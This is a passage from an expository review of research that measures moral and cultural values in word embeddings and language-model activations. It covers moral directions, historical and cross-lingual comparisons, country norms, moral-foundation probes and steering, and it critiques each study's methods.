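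This is a reasonable defence of the measurements. Correlating a projection with 234 people's answers doesn't prescribe anything, just as a poll showing that most people approve of eating meat isn't advice to eat it. Talat and colleagues' claim that any model which gives moral judgments is normative seems too strong for a score that researchers present as an estimate of opinion. It is more convincing for Delphi, whose answers were phrased as verdicts.

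Schramowski and colleagues also used the moral direction to control what another model writes. GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produces text one word at a time by choosing among likely next words. They added each candidate word to the text, scored the result, and removed the candidates that brought the score below a threshold, but always kept at least five. They tested this on prompts that tend to lead to insults and other offensive text. Without the filter, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 71 per cent of the prompts that were already toxic, according to an automatic rating service. With a threshold of 0, the figure fell to 31 per cent.

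The filter worked, but a direction that measured only pleasantness might have done almost as well, because insults are unpleasant as well as wrong. The experiment also doesn't show that a moral direction guides GPT-2's own behaviour, because the scores came from a separate model. When the filter uses the score to restrict GPT-2's words, the score is no longer only a description. Eating meat scored −0.6, so with a threshold of 0 the filter would tend to steer GPT-2 away from approving or even neutral sentences about it. It is also less clear whose opinions the score reflects than whose opinions a poll reports. Schramowski and colleagues say that the norms come from the unknown group of people who wrote BERT's training text, and neither of the groups they surveyed agreed with the score on eating meat.

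## Value differences between periods, languages and countries

The moral direction gives "eating meat" a single score, although the students in Darmstadt and the online participants disagreed about it. Communities also disagree about divorce, gambling and the death penalty. If text reflects a community's evaluations, vectors from different communities' texts should differ on the topics the communities disagree about. This is a harder test than matching average ratings, because people everywhere share most evaluations, such as the nearly universal preference for kindness over cruelty. A method can therefore agree well with survey answers from every country and still miss the differences between them.

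Researchers have used both text written by a community (for example, a Nigerian newspaper) and text written about it by outsiders (for example, a British guidebook to Nigeria). A model trained on guidebooks would reflect what outsiders write, which may not be what Nigerians value. Studies also differ in whether they compare vectors or output probabilities, meaning how likely a language model is to produce one answer rather than another. These probabilities depend on the wording of the question as well as on what the model has learned about the topic.

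### Social class in twentieth-century books

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used word vectors to trace what was associated with wealth, education and virtue in twentieth-century books. They trained a separate word2vec model on text from each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s. The text came from Google's scanned library, which covers about 6 per cent of all books ever published.

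For each aspect of class, they collected pairs of opposites from five thesauri, including two from 1903 and 1912 so that the lists would also suit older books. The affluence direction averages the differences between the word vectors in 42 pairs, such as "rich" and "poor". The education direction uses pairs such as "literate" and "illiterate", and the morality direction uses pairs such as "honest" and "dishonest" or "virtuous" and "sinful". They also built directions for status, gender, employment (owner versus worker) and cultivation (refined taste and manners). A word's score on a direction is the cosine between its vector and that direction, as in Kozlowski's later study of Gemma-3.

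To check the method, they asked 398 Americans to rate 59 words for jobs, foods, sports, music and the like. One question, for example, was how working-class or upper-class a steak is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the scores from three sets of vectors as follows:

| Source of the vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's books, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
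| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The historical analysis left out race because the embeddings trained on books did poorly on it. The number of word pairs also mattered, since affluence directions built from a single pair correlated with the class ratings at only about 0.2 on average.

The historical comparison used a 1958 survey in which 30 college students rated 360 common words on 20 scales. Vectors from books of the 1950s correlated significantly with the ratings on every scale, and the correlations were above 0.6 for good-bad and kind-cruel. These two scales are the closest thing to a check on the morality direction. Neither survey had a scale for education.

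The clearest change was in the education direction, which was only weakly related to affluence in the 1900s but by the 1990s was closer to it than any other direction. Kozlowski and colleagues also used regression to predict the affluence scores of the 50,000 most common words from their education and cultivation scores. In the first half of the century, if two words had equal cultivation scores, the one with the higher education score tended to score slightly lower on affluence. By the 1990s, it tended to score higher. Education had become associated with affluence independently of cultivation, whereas earlier the two were linked only through cultivation.

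Most other relations between the directions barely changed, although individual words moved a good deal. Words' scores in one decade usually correlated with those in the next at above 0.9, but scores from the 1900s and the 1990s correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7. At the start of the century, "lords" and "governor" were among the words furthest toward the owner's side of the employment direction, and by the end of the century "speculator" and "mogul" had replaced them. Some changes had no obvious explanation, such as "patient" becoming one of the words most typical of employees, and Kozlowski and colleagues warn against inventing one.

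Throughout the century, morality lay close to cultivation and education, while employment leaned the other way, with owners on the less moral side. Part of this pattern may come from the choice of word pairs rather than from a belief among writers that educated people were virtuous and bosses wicked. Most pairs for education, and many for cultivation and morality, set an approving word against the same word with a negative prefix, as in "educated" and "uneducated" or "principled" and "unprincipled", whereas "employer" and "employee" do not differ in this way. The morality pairs also include "noble", "chivalrous" and "villainous", which all began as words about social rank. These features stay much the same from decade to decade, so they could produce a stable closeness between the directions but are less likely to explain a change, which makes the finding about education more reliable than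 the finding about virtue.

The vectors did not always follow the economy. Garg and colleagues' occupation scores did follow the census, and education might likewise have moved towards affluence simply because graduates came to earn more. But affluence leaned slightly towards femininity, although men earned and owned more, and in the 1900s "perfume" and "jewels" were among the nouns closest to the affluent end. Kozlowski and colleagues explain this by the habit of displaying a family's wealth through its women's clothes and jewellery, which would mean that the vectors reflected how writers pictured wealth rather than who had it.

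### "Slavery" and "democracy" since 1800

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) studied moral change directly, again with word vectors. It used existing vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1999 and took its anchor words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, psychologists' list of words typical of each foundation's virtues and vices.

The method classifies a word in three steps. It decides whether the word is morally relevant at all, then whether it belongs with the virtues or the vices, and then which of ten categories fits best (a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations). For the first step, the anchors on the irrelevant side were words that people rate as neither pleasant nor unpleasant. At each step the program averages the anchor vectors of every class and gives a word with vector q the probability

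p(class | q) ∝ exp(−distance from q to the class average)

The log odds of virtue against vice equal a word's distance from the vice average minus its distance from the virtue average. If "slavery" were 1.2 from both averages, its probability of virtue would be 50 per cent. If it were later 1.5 from the virtue average and 1.1 from the vice average, that probability would fall to 40 per cent.

Xie and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one anchor word at a time and classifying it using the rest. With vectors from the 1990s, the method was right for 84 per cent of words on moral relevance, 90 per cent on virtue against vice, and 59 per cent on the ten categories. Guessing would give 50, 50 and 10 per cent. They also compared the virtue scores of about 12,000 words with ratings of pleasantness and found a correlation of 0.43. They expected an imperfect match, since "dessert" is pleasant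 without being virtuous. However, we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the scores measure morality or just measure pleasantness badly.

In the early nineteenth century, "slavery" was on the border between virtue and vice. It then moved towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved towards virtue, and by the end of the period it fit best in the fairness category. Both changes are what historians would expect.

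The agreement is less impressive given how the scores arise. The dictionary lists words of obedience and command among the virtues of authority, and words for violence and war among the vices of harm. "Slavery" could therefore have started near the border because early texts mention masters and obedience, then moved towards vice because later texts discuss a war, without any change in people's approval of it. When Xie and colleagues searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest moral shifts, they found a plausible shift towards vice for "propaganda", but also implausible ones for "cheerfulness" and "candour". Of the 20 words with the largest shifts in either direction, 13 had authority as their earliest category, including "humiliation" and "cheerfulness". In older text, words seem to be assigned to this category for reasons unrelated to morality.

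A word can also move because its meaning changes. "Gay" became more morally relevant in the twentieth century, but it had also come to refer to homosexuality, so its path reflects both the new meaning and people's attitudes toward the old and new subjects. Interpreting a path would require looking at the passages behind it. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) presents a method for finding the textual sources of a change automatically.

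Xie and colleagues also compared the scores from the 1990s with a Pew Research Center survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality. They report a visible correspondence between the two. The evidence is weak because it covers only eight topics, and it concerns which topics people find acceptable on average, not how opinion changed. No surveys exist to check the nineteenth-century scores.

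### Word meanings in 41 languages

Vectors from separate languages are hard to compare because the coordinates of a French model are unrelated to those of an English one. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) solved this by comparing patterns of similarity within each language. It used existing word vectors trained on the Wikipedias of 41 languages, and dictionary translations for 1,010 everyday concepts.

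To compare English "beautiful" with French "beau", the program finds the words closest to "beautiful" in English, looks up their French translations, and measures how close the translations are to "beau". Three of the closest words are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities to "beautiful" of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. Their French translations have similarities to "beau" of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The alignment is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, which would be 0.16 for these three words alone. The full calculation uses 100 neighbours, repeats the procedure starting from French, and averages the two results.

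Thompson and colleagues checked the measure against people's judgments of how similar translated words are in meaning. The correlations were 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English, so the measure is a poor guide to any single pair of words but can show tendencies across many. Alignment was highest, between 0.49 and 0.84, for numbers, units of time and close relatives. "Dog" averaged 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "branch" only 0.12. When they aligned English with itself, using vectors from two different bodies of text, the average was 0.53.

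Thompson and colleagues found that words aligned better between languages whose speakers had more cultural traits in common. They measured cultural similarity with 92 traits from an anthropological database, covering matters such as marriage, farming and political organisation. The relationship held after controlling for how closely related the languages are and how far apart their speakers live. Culture, history and geography together accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in alignment between languages.

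The results by subject are less encouraging for the study of values. The link between alignment and cultural similarity was strongest for words about food and drink (0.29), time (0.27) and animals (0.26). For words about emotion, it was among the weakest and not statistically significant. The vectors reflect cultural differences, but the best-documented ones concern how people live, and there is no comparable result for what they approve of. Alignment also cannot separate differences in evaluation from other differences in meaning. English speakers rate "impressed" as clearly pleasant, while Italian speakers rate "impressionato" as more negative. That difference should lower the alignment of the two words, but so would a difference in topic or in secondary senses.

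Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied 35 languages and found that abstract meanings vary more between languages than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues had found no significant relationship between concreteness and variation across languages. Moral terms are mostly abstract, so if Lewis and colleagues are right, words such as "honour" and "duty" should be among those that differ most. A researcher would still need something like a good-bad direction in each language to show that the differences are moral.

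### Survey questions with a blank

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, used the models' output probabilities to compare them with two surveys, question by question. They chose 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or region, such as Romanian, Tagalog and Korean. One survey was the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, politics, family and morality since 1981. The other, developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, describes countries on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

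They rewrote each survey question as a sentence with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". They translated it by machine and scored it by

log P("important") − log P("unimportant")

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each word in the gap. They tested three multilingual models of the BERT type, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, and ranked the 13 countries by score and by survey answers.

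The models did give different answers in different languages. On the World Values Survey questions, between 42 and 51 per cent of country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But the differences did not match those between the populations. These are the rank correlations for five of the eleven categories of questions:

| Category | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical values | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
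| Religious values | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.37 |
| Social values | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Security | 0.38 | −0.22 | 0.09 |
| Science and technology | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

None of the 33 correlations in the full set was statistically significant, and they averaged about 0.07. The correlations with Hofstede's dimensions ranged from −0.44 to 0.38, and none was significant either. With only 13 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the analysis could easily miss a single moderate relationship. The small number of countries does not explain why the correlations for ethical values were close to zero in all three models. Results also often differed between models, even between mBERT and XLM, which were both trained on Wikipedia.

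The test may have been too crude to find what the models had learned. If the word for "unimportant" is rarer relative to the word for "important" in Korean than in Romanian, the Korean scores will be higher whatever Koreans value. Translation can also change how strong a word is. The study gives good evidence that these output probabilities do not measure national values, but weaker evidence that the values are absent from the models. Hämmerl and colleagues' sentence vectors also failed to match questionnaire answers, so the gap-filling format is less likely to be the only cause of the mismatch.

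### Moral norms by country

Another approach is to use only English and name the country in the text. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, did this using both vectors and output probabilities. They projected the Sentence-BERT vectors of phrases such as "getting a divorce in", followed by a country's name, onto the model's moral direction. They also gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 sentences such as "In Japan getting a divorce is always justifiable", and compared the probability of the last word with its probability when "always" was replaced by "never". They made the same kind of comparison with four similar pairs of verdicts, and also gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions.

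The human answers came from the World Values Survey, for 55 countries and 19 topics, and from the Pew survey that Xie and colleagues had used.

| Model and measurement | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (large), output probabilities | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, output probabilities | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, multiple-choice answers | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Ramezani and Xu conclude that the models capture different countries' norms to some extent, but much less well than the norms of English speakers. On the answers the Darmstadt researchers had collected online, the moral direction reached 0.79 and GPT-3's probabilities reached 0.85. Sentence-BERT's vectors and GPT-2 did particularly badly on country-specific norms.

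Even the correlations in the table overstate how well the models capture differences between countries, because each one pools every topic with every country. Suppose people in country A rate violence at −0.9 and divorce at 0.4, and people in country B rate them at −0.7 and −0.2. A model that gives violence −0.5 and divorce 0.1 for both countries would correlate with these four ratings at 0.90. It would have learned that people in both countries dislike violence more than divorce, but nothing about how A and B differ. A stricter test would take one topic at a time and check whether the model ranks the countries correctly.

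The models matched survey answers better for rich Western countries than for the rest. For countries outside that group, GPT-3's scores made political violence, wife-beating and the death penalty look more acceptable than the people surveyed there found them. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text often mentions such events together with these countries, which may lead a model to rate them as acceptable there. The same problem gave "detective" a low score in the theft example, but here the error misrepresents a whole population as tolerant of violence. For rich Western countries, the scores made homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage look less acceptable than people there found them.

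Ramezani and Xu then trained the models further on the survey data. The models' estimates improved for countries around the world but got worse for English speakers' norms. The models can therefore store such information, but here they learned it from the survey rather than from ordinary text. GPT-3 may have already seen material about one of the surveys, since it could reproduce sentences from Pew's website. However, its scores and its ranking of countries differed from the published ones, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

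### Countries in the activations of newer models

Newer models are much larger and are trained on far more text, so they might not fail as BERT and GPT-2 did. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) examined activations in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, using 9,261 short scenarios based on an online guide to customs in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model is asked what the host should do with it. According to the guide, the host should set it aside and open it later.

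They recorded the activation as the model began its answer and averaged it over each country's scenarios to get one vector per country. They then compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between countries' answers in the World Values Survey, for the 43 countries in both. The table also shows how often two other language models judged the free-form answers to fit the documented custom. Human raters agreed with these models' judgements in about 86 per cent of cases.

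| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with survey distances | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Fitting answers, no country named | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Fitting answers, country named | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Fitting answers, country named with a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The correlations with the survey are positive in all three models, an improvement on the near-zero results of 2022, but some of the match could have other causes. Each country has its own scenarios, so two countries' vectors may be close because the guide describes similar situations for both. Neighbouring countries also tend to resemble each other in many ways besides values.

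Language models are still biased towards English-speaking countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Adding "the United States" changed the models' activations less than adding any other country, as if the United States were already the default. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the answers for that country, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

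Arif and colleagues also added a false custom to the prompt, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The models then gave fitting answers less often than when the prompt named no country. To find out whether the false statement had erased the models' knowledge of the country or only overridden it, the researchers blocked the later parts of the prompt and the answer from drawing on the words of the false custom. This raised the share of fitting answers from 18 to 58 per cent in Llama, almost exactly the level without the false statement, and from 14 to 67 per cent in Gemma. The models still contained the information about the country, but their answers had followed the false statement.

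This experiment shows that information about a country's customs can guide an answer, which a correlation alone could not show. That information still describes other people, like the anthropologist's chart of what a community finds disgusting. Most of the customs concern manners, such as when to open a gift or how to criticise a colleague, so the results may not extend to moral questions such as divorce or corruption.

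*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) examines values more directly. Researchers on the World Values Survey summarise countries' values on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Dang and colleagues turned survey questions into everyday dilemmas, because models often give neutral or cautious answers to direct questions. They measured the probabilities that three open models assigned to the possible choices, and steered the models' activations along each axis, aiming to match the values of four cultures.

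The size of the shift in answers varied a great deal. Steering along one axis also shifted the answers on the other, in line with the correlation between the axes among human respondents. Dang and colleagues found the same coupling when they changed the prompt instead of the activations. This coupling resembles the result of the experiment in which moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made Gemma more likely to call winter kind. The models have apparently learned that certain values go together across societies, but a model could learn this general pattern without placing any particular country correctly.

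The earlier failures have therefore become less severe, but the 2022 and 2026 studies tested different things. Arora and colleagues changed the language without naming a country, while Arif and colleagues named the country and tested what the model had learned about it. A model could do well on the second test because it was trained on many descriptions of Indonesia, and still express the values of English-speaking countries when someone writes to it in Indonesian.

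### Whose values a text contains

All of these comparisons treat a language, a country or a decade as a community with one set of values. Arora and colleagues therefore chose languages mostly confined to one place, but they acknowledge that the method still ignores minorities and people living abroad. The assumption fails outright for Arabic, English and Spanish. Vectors from Spanish text combine the writing of people from Argentina, Mexico and Spain, so no single national survey is the right benchmark for them.

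Researchers can separate language from culture by holding one of them fixed. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares the answers of four recent models with the World Values Survey for several countries per language, including Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, and Britain, Kenya and the United States for English. If a model's answers moved closer to the survey results only when the language changed, and not when the prompt named Kenya instead of Britain, the model would be using language as a stand-in for culture. Besides Wikipedia, Lewis and colleagues used English essays that 38,500 people with different native languages had written for a language test. Differences between those essays cannot come from the vocabulary of separate languages, but they could come from habits of grammar and translation as well as from culture.

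The people who write are also not typical of their population. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to a "literary public", since poor and marginalised Americans rarely published books. The Google data they used narrow the group further. They contain only five-word phrases that occur more than 40 times in the whole collection, so they omit unusual opinions expressed in unusual words but count every repetition of a stock phrase. Arora and colleagues similarly note that a small group of editors writes most of Wikipedia. When they counted, it had about 2.7 million articles in German and about 43,000 in Tagalog, the language they used for the Philippines. Only around 7 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English.

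A change in who writes can look like a change in values. If books that mentioned slavery were evenly split between defending and condemning it in 1820, but opponents published four times as many as defenders by 1850, the vector for "slavery" would move towards vice even if nobody had changed sides. Winning the right to publish is itself a moral and political change, so the shift still matters to historians, but it differs from the change of opinion that a falling score seems to show.

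Surveys can also be distorted, because people may tell an interviewer what sounds respectable. Arora and colleagues cite research suggesting that people express different views on Twitter than in surveys. When vectors and surveys disagree, the vectors may misrepresent the population's views but accurately reflect its public writing. Deciding between these explanations would require surveying the writers themselves, which none of these studies did.

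Translated text is another problem, because it carries the original author's associations into a language whose speakers may not share them. Suppose that in texts by native writers of some language, "divorce" occurs near "shameful" 60 times and near "sensible" 20 times, and that in English the numbers are reversed. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1.58 for the first language and −1.58 for English, a difference of 3.17. If translations from English replace half of the texts in the first language, both of its counts become 40, and the difference shrinks to 1.58. The problem especially affects smaller languages, because their Wikipedias often include articles that editors or programs have translated from English.

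Some methods go further and train a model to give a sentence and its translation the same vector. The version of XLM-R that scored nearly the same in all five languages studied by Hämmerl and colleagues was trained this way. Such training is useful for searching documents in several languages, but it also penalizes differences in how two communities use a word. A difference that remains after it therefore deserves more attention than an agreement, which the training may have produced.

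## Moral foundations inside large language models

Moral Foundations Theory treats cruelty and treason as violations of different concerns, care and loyalty. A single scale from good to bad cannot distinguish them, because both belong near the bad end. If language models learn this distinction from text, their activations should differ between sentences about cruelty and sentences about treason, and the same difference should appear in new sentences.

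Two studies looked for a separate direction for each foundation and drew different conclusions. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, concluded that models divide moral content into several dimensions, which they took as support for the view that human morality has several parts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that the directions for different foundations overlap, and found no evidence of the theory's split between individualizing and binding foundations.

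A direction for a moral foundation indicates which concern a text raises, not whether the text describes something good or bad. A post that praises a nurse can therefore score as high on care as one that condemns a bully. Models could represent kinds of moral concern in this way without representing which things are better or worse.

### Human labels and the foundations

An earlier study, *Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024), looked for the foundations in a sentence encoder. It used about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled each tweet as non-moral or as belonging to one or more of ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations.

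Park and his co-authors compared an existing encoder with two versions that they trained further on the tweets. They trained one without the labels and trained the other to place tweets with the same labels close together and tweets with different labels further apart. Only the version trained with labels produced visible clusters for the foundations, including for new tweets.

Park and colleagues also had a program sort the words of an independent moral dictionary into ten clusters, using each encoder's vectors. They measured purity, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Purity was 0.71 for the encoder trained with labels, 0.56 for the existing encoder and 0.45 for the one trained on tweets without labels. They concluded that an encoder needs human labels to separate the foundations.

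That conclusion is too strong if it means that the other encoders lack the information. Clustering finds the largest differences between texts, and texts may differ more in subject than in moral foundation. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered one language model's activations for moral sentences without labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Yet classifiers trained with labels recognised each foundation almost perfectly. Yu and her co-authors also cite a 2025 preprint by Behnam Karami, Fatemeh Zandi and Javad Hatami, which found that simple classifiers can identify the foundations from activations, especially in a model's middle layers.

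### Five directions in fourteen models

To build their directions, Yu and colleagues began with about 130 one-sentence scenarios that psychologists had written to illustrate moral violations. In one example of emotional harm, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini to write more scenarios in the same style, for a total of 1,325. These covered the five foundations and a control category of social norms, with a little over 200 in each. Violations of social norms, such as wearing pyjamas to a wedding, are odd or impolite but not immoral.

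They ran every scenario through a model and recorded the activation h at the end of the text, at each layer. The vector for care is

v(care) = mean of h over care scenarios − mean of h over social-norm scenarios

divided by its own length. For some comparisons, they subtracted the mean for another foundation instead.

The next test of the vectors used Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations, limited to posts with a single label and high agreement. Each post's score is the projection of its activation on the vector. If the care vector captures something general, posts labelled as care should score higher on it than posts in a non-moral baseline. This is a fairly demanding test, because Reddit posts are very different from one-sentence scenarios about strangers.

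The study covered seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. To measure separation, the researchers calculated how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the other group. They then divided this distance by the typical spread of scores within a group. The separation was between 0.16 and 0.71 for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation.

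These are small to moderate differences. The study also reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen post with the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post. Guessing gives 0.5. Every combination was above 0.55, but the median base model reached only 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest foundation, and 0.61 for authority, the strongest. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, even a separation of 0.71 gives an AUC of about 0.69. For most posts the score would be a poor guide to the label, although Yu and her co-authors describe the foundations as "highly separable linear axes".

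For each foundation, the figures also come from the layer with the largest separation, out of those where posts with that foundation scored higher than the baseline. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and taking the largest of many values tends to exaggerate an effect. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the layer with one set of posts and measuring the separation with another. They checked other measures of separation and reached the same conclusions, but they used the same selected layers.

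The sign of the effect was also unstable. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts with the foundation scored below the baseline at 33 per cent of layers. A meaningless vector would do this about half the time. Testing random directions in the same way would show how much of the separation at the best layer comes from selecting that layer and from ordinary differences in subject between groups of posts.

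### Before and after post-training

Base models have not gone through post-training (the instruction tuning and other training that turns them into chatbots), so they are better evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. The foundations were separable to some degree in all seven base models, so Yu and colleagues concluded that post-training reorganises this structure rather than creating it.

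The effects of post-training varied between model families. At the base model's best layer, separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and separation for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, it changed by at most 0.14. Training a chatbot to behave well may therefore make these directions more or less distinct.

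Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. The share of layers with the wrong sign fell from 33 to 4 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters and from 25 to 3 per cent in the one with 70 billion. The study can't identify the cause, because the companies' post-training methods differ in many ways.

Reblitz-Richardson followed one model, OLMo-2 1B, during its original training on text. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes saved copies from many stages of training. At the start, classifiers could not distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, averaging 51 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached 73 per cent after 1,000 steps and 97 per cent after 5,000. No one had yet trained the model to give acceptable answers, so whatever the classifiers detected must have come from its training text.

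### What the sparse features respond to

A direction that separates care posts from others could combine several unrelated differences. To take the directions apart, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of only a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, each f measures how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most f values are zero. In two of the models, 64 of about 131,000 features were active at a time. Because so few are active, researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

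At every fourth layer, the researchers took the ten features whose directions were closest to each foundation's vector. They searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and had another language model, GPT-5.1, describe what the passages had in common. Five people who knew the theory checked the descriptions and corrected about 8 per cent of them.

Some features fit their assigned moral foundation well. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, care features respond to condemnations of bullying and to definitions of compassion. Other features seem to track topics rather than moral concepts. One feature assigned to authority responds to assistants and to job titles such as assistant professor. A feature assigned to care responds to descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food, and one assigned to fairness responds to discussions of how strong the evidence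 in a medical study is. In Qwen3-30B, several authority features respond to the founding of institutions.

A passage about an assistant professor mentions a hierarchy without any judgment about whether people ought to respect it. The features suggest that a foundation's vector combines moral concern with the subjects where that concern usually arises, such as government for authority and health for care, but they don't show how much of each it contains. The search found no clear feature for loyalty, which Yu and her co-authors attribute to the limited number of documents.

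### Steering questionnaire answers

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues added them to the models' activations while the models answered a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They used seven strengths, from −20 to +20 per cent of the usual length of an activation. They calculated each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the ratings 1 to 5, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on 4 counts as 3.5.

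In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the foundation's vector raised the score for that foundation and subtracting it lowered the score, and the effect was nearly linear. At these strengths, scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

The 68 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers tried every layer and kept those where the score rose with the strength of the vector and a straight line explained at least 90 per cent of the variation. They then chose the layer with the steepest response. A combination counted as a success if at least one layer passed. Small changes to a network often have roughly linear effects, whatever the direction, and with dozens of layers a random direction would also have many chances to raise the score, so the experiment should have included random directions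 as a control.

The changes were also modest. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope of 1.42 means the strongest steering moved the answer by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale, compared with about 0.08 points in the base version. Post-training made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B easier to steer and the Qwen models harder, by a factor of two to four.

The main results show each vector's effect only on its own foundation. If the care vector raised the scores for fairness and loyalty just as much, the vectors would not be controlling separate concerns. A vector that made a model choose higher ratings in general might also pass the test. Reblitz-Richardson compared each foundation with the others in a small experiment on OLMo-2 7B. Removing one foundation's direction disturbed the model's continuations of texts about that foundation more than its continuations of texts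 about the others. Reblitz-Richardson calls this result preliminary because the experiment also lacked a control with random directions.

Steering with the sparse features had a stronger effect than steering with the original vectors in 17 of 20 cases. This confirms that the features influence the answers, but it doesn't show that they represent moral concerns, since mentioning bullying and suffering in a prompt might also lead a model to rate care as more important.

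Yu and colleagues also steered the models along the direction from authority to care and gave them a different questionnaire, about general values. The theory predicts that answers should shift towards concern for others and away from tradition and conformity. Answers shifted in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of 84 tests, although a third of these tests used averages that overlap with the rest. On a question about political views, the models should have become more liberal, but only 4 of 14 did. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write in the main text that steering recovered the known link between binding foundations and conservatism.

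### Six probes and the angles between them

Reblitz-Richardson used probes instead of differences between means, and added liberty as a sixth foundation. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence raises a moral issue and the other is neutral but similar in length, structure and subject. An invented example pairs "She mocked the boy's stammer" with "She noted the boy's address". A probe learned from 32 pairs to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, using activations averaged over each sentence, and was tested on the other 8.

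The probes classified at least 14 of the 16 test sentences correctly at every layer of OLMo-2 1B. They were this accurate even at the earliest layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, so individual words are probably enough to get most of the answers right, as "mocked" would be in the invented pair.

If the model had only a general detector for moral content, the six probes' directions would be almost the same, and the cosines between them would be close to 1. If it represented the foundations as unrelated, the cosines would be close to 0. The mean cosine at a typical middle layer was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

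A simple model helps to interpret this number. Suppose each direction is the sum of a part u that all six share and a part e that belongs to one foundation only, where u and all the e's have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

direction = √c · u + √(1 − c) · e

The cosine between any two such directions is c, so a mean cosine of 0.26 means that the shared part makes up about a quarter of each direction's squared length and the rest is specific to the foundation.

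Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five dimensions, but acknowledges that this isn't evidence about morality, because the calculation can't give more than five for six directions, and six random directions would also give five.

### What the directions share

To test whether any six probes would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more on non-moral contrasts: sentiment, formality, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic. These probes used the same method and amount of data and were just as accurate. Their mean cosine was 0.013, so the overlap between the moral directions does not come from the method.

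Another comparison revealed an error that is easy to make. When the study contrasted all six non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each concept its own matched sentences, the mean cosine rose to 0.53. The cause is the repeated subtraction of the same baseline. Suppose that the average activations a₁ and a₂ for two unrelated concepts and the baseline b all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then

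(a₁ − b) · (a₂ − b) = b · b = 1

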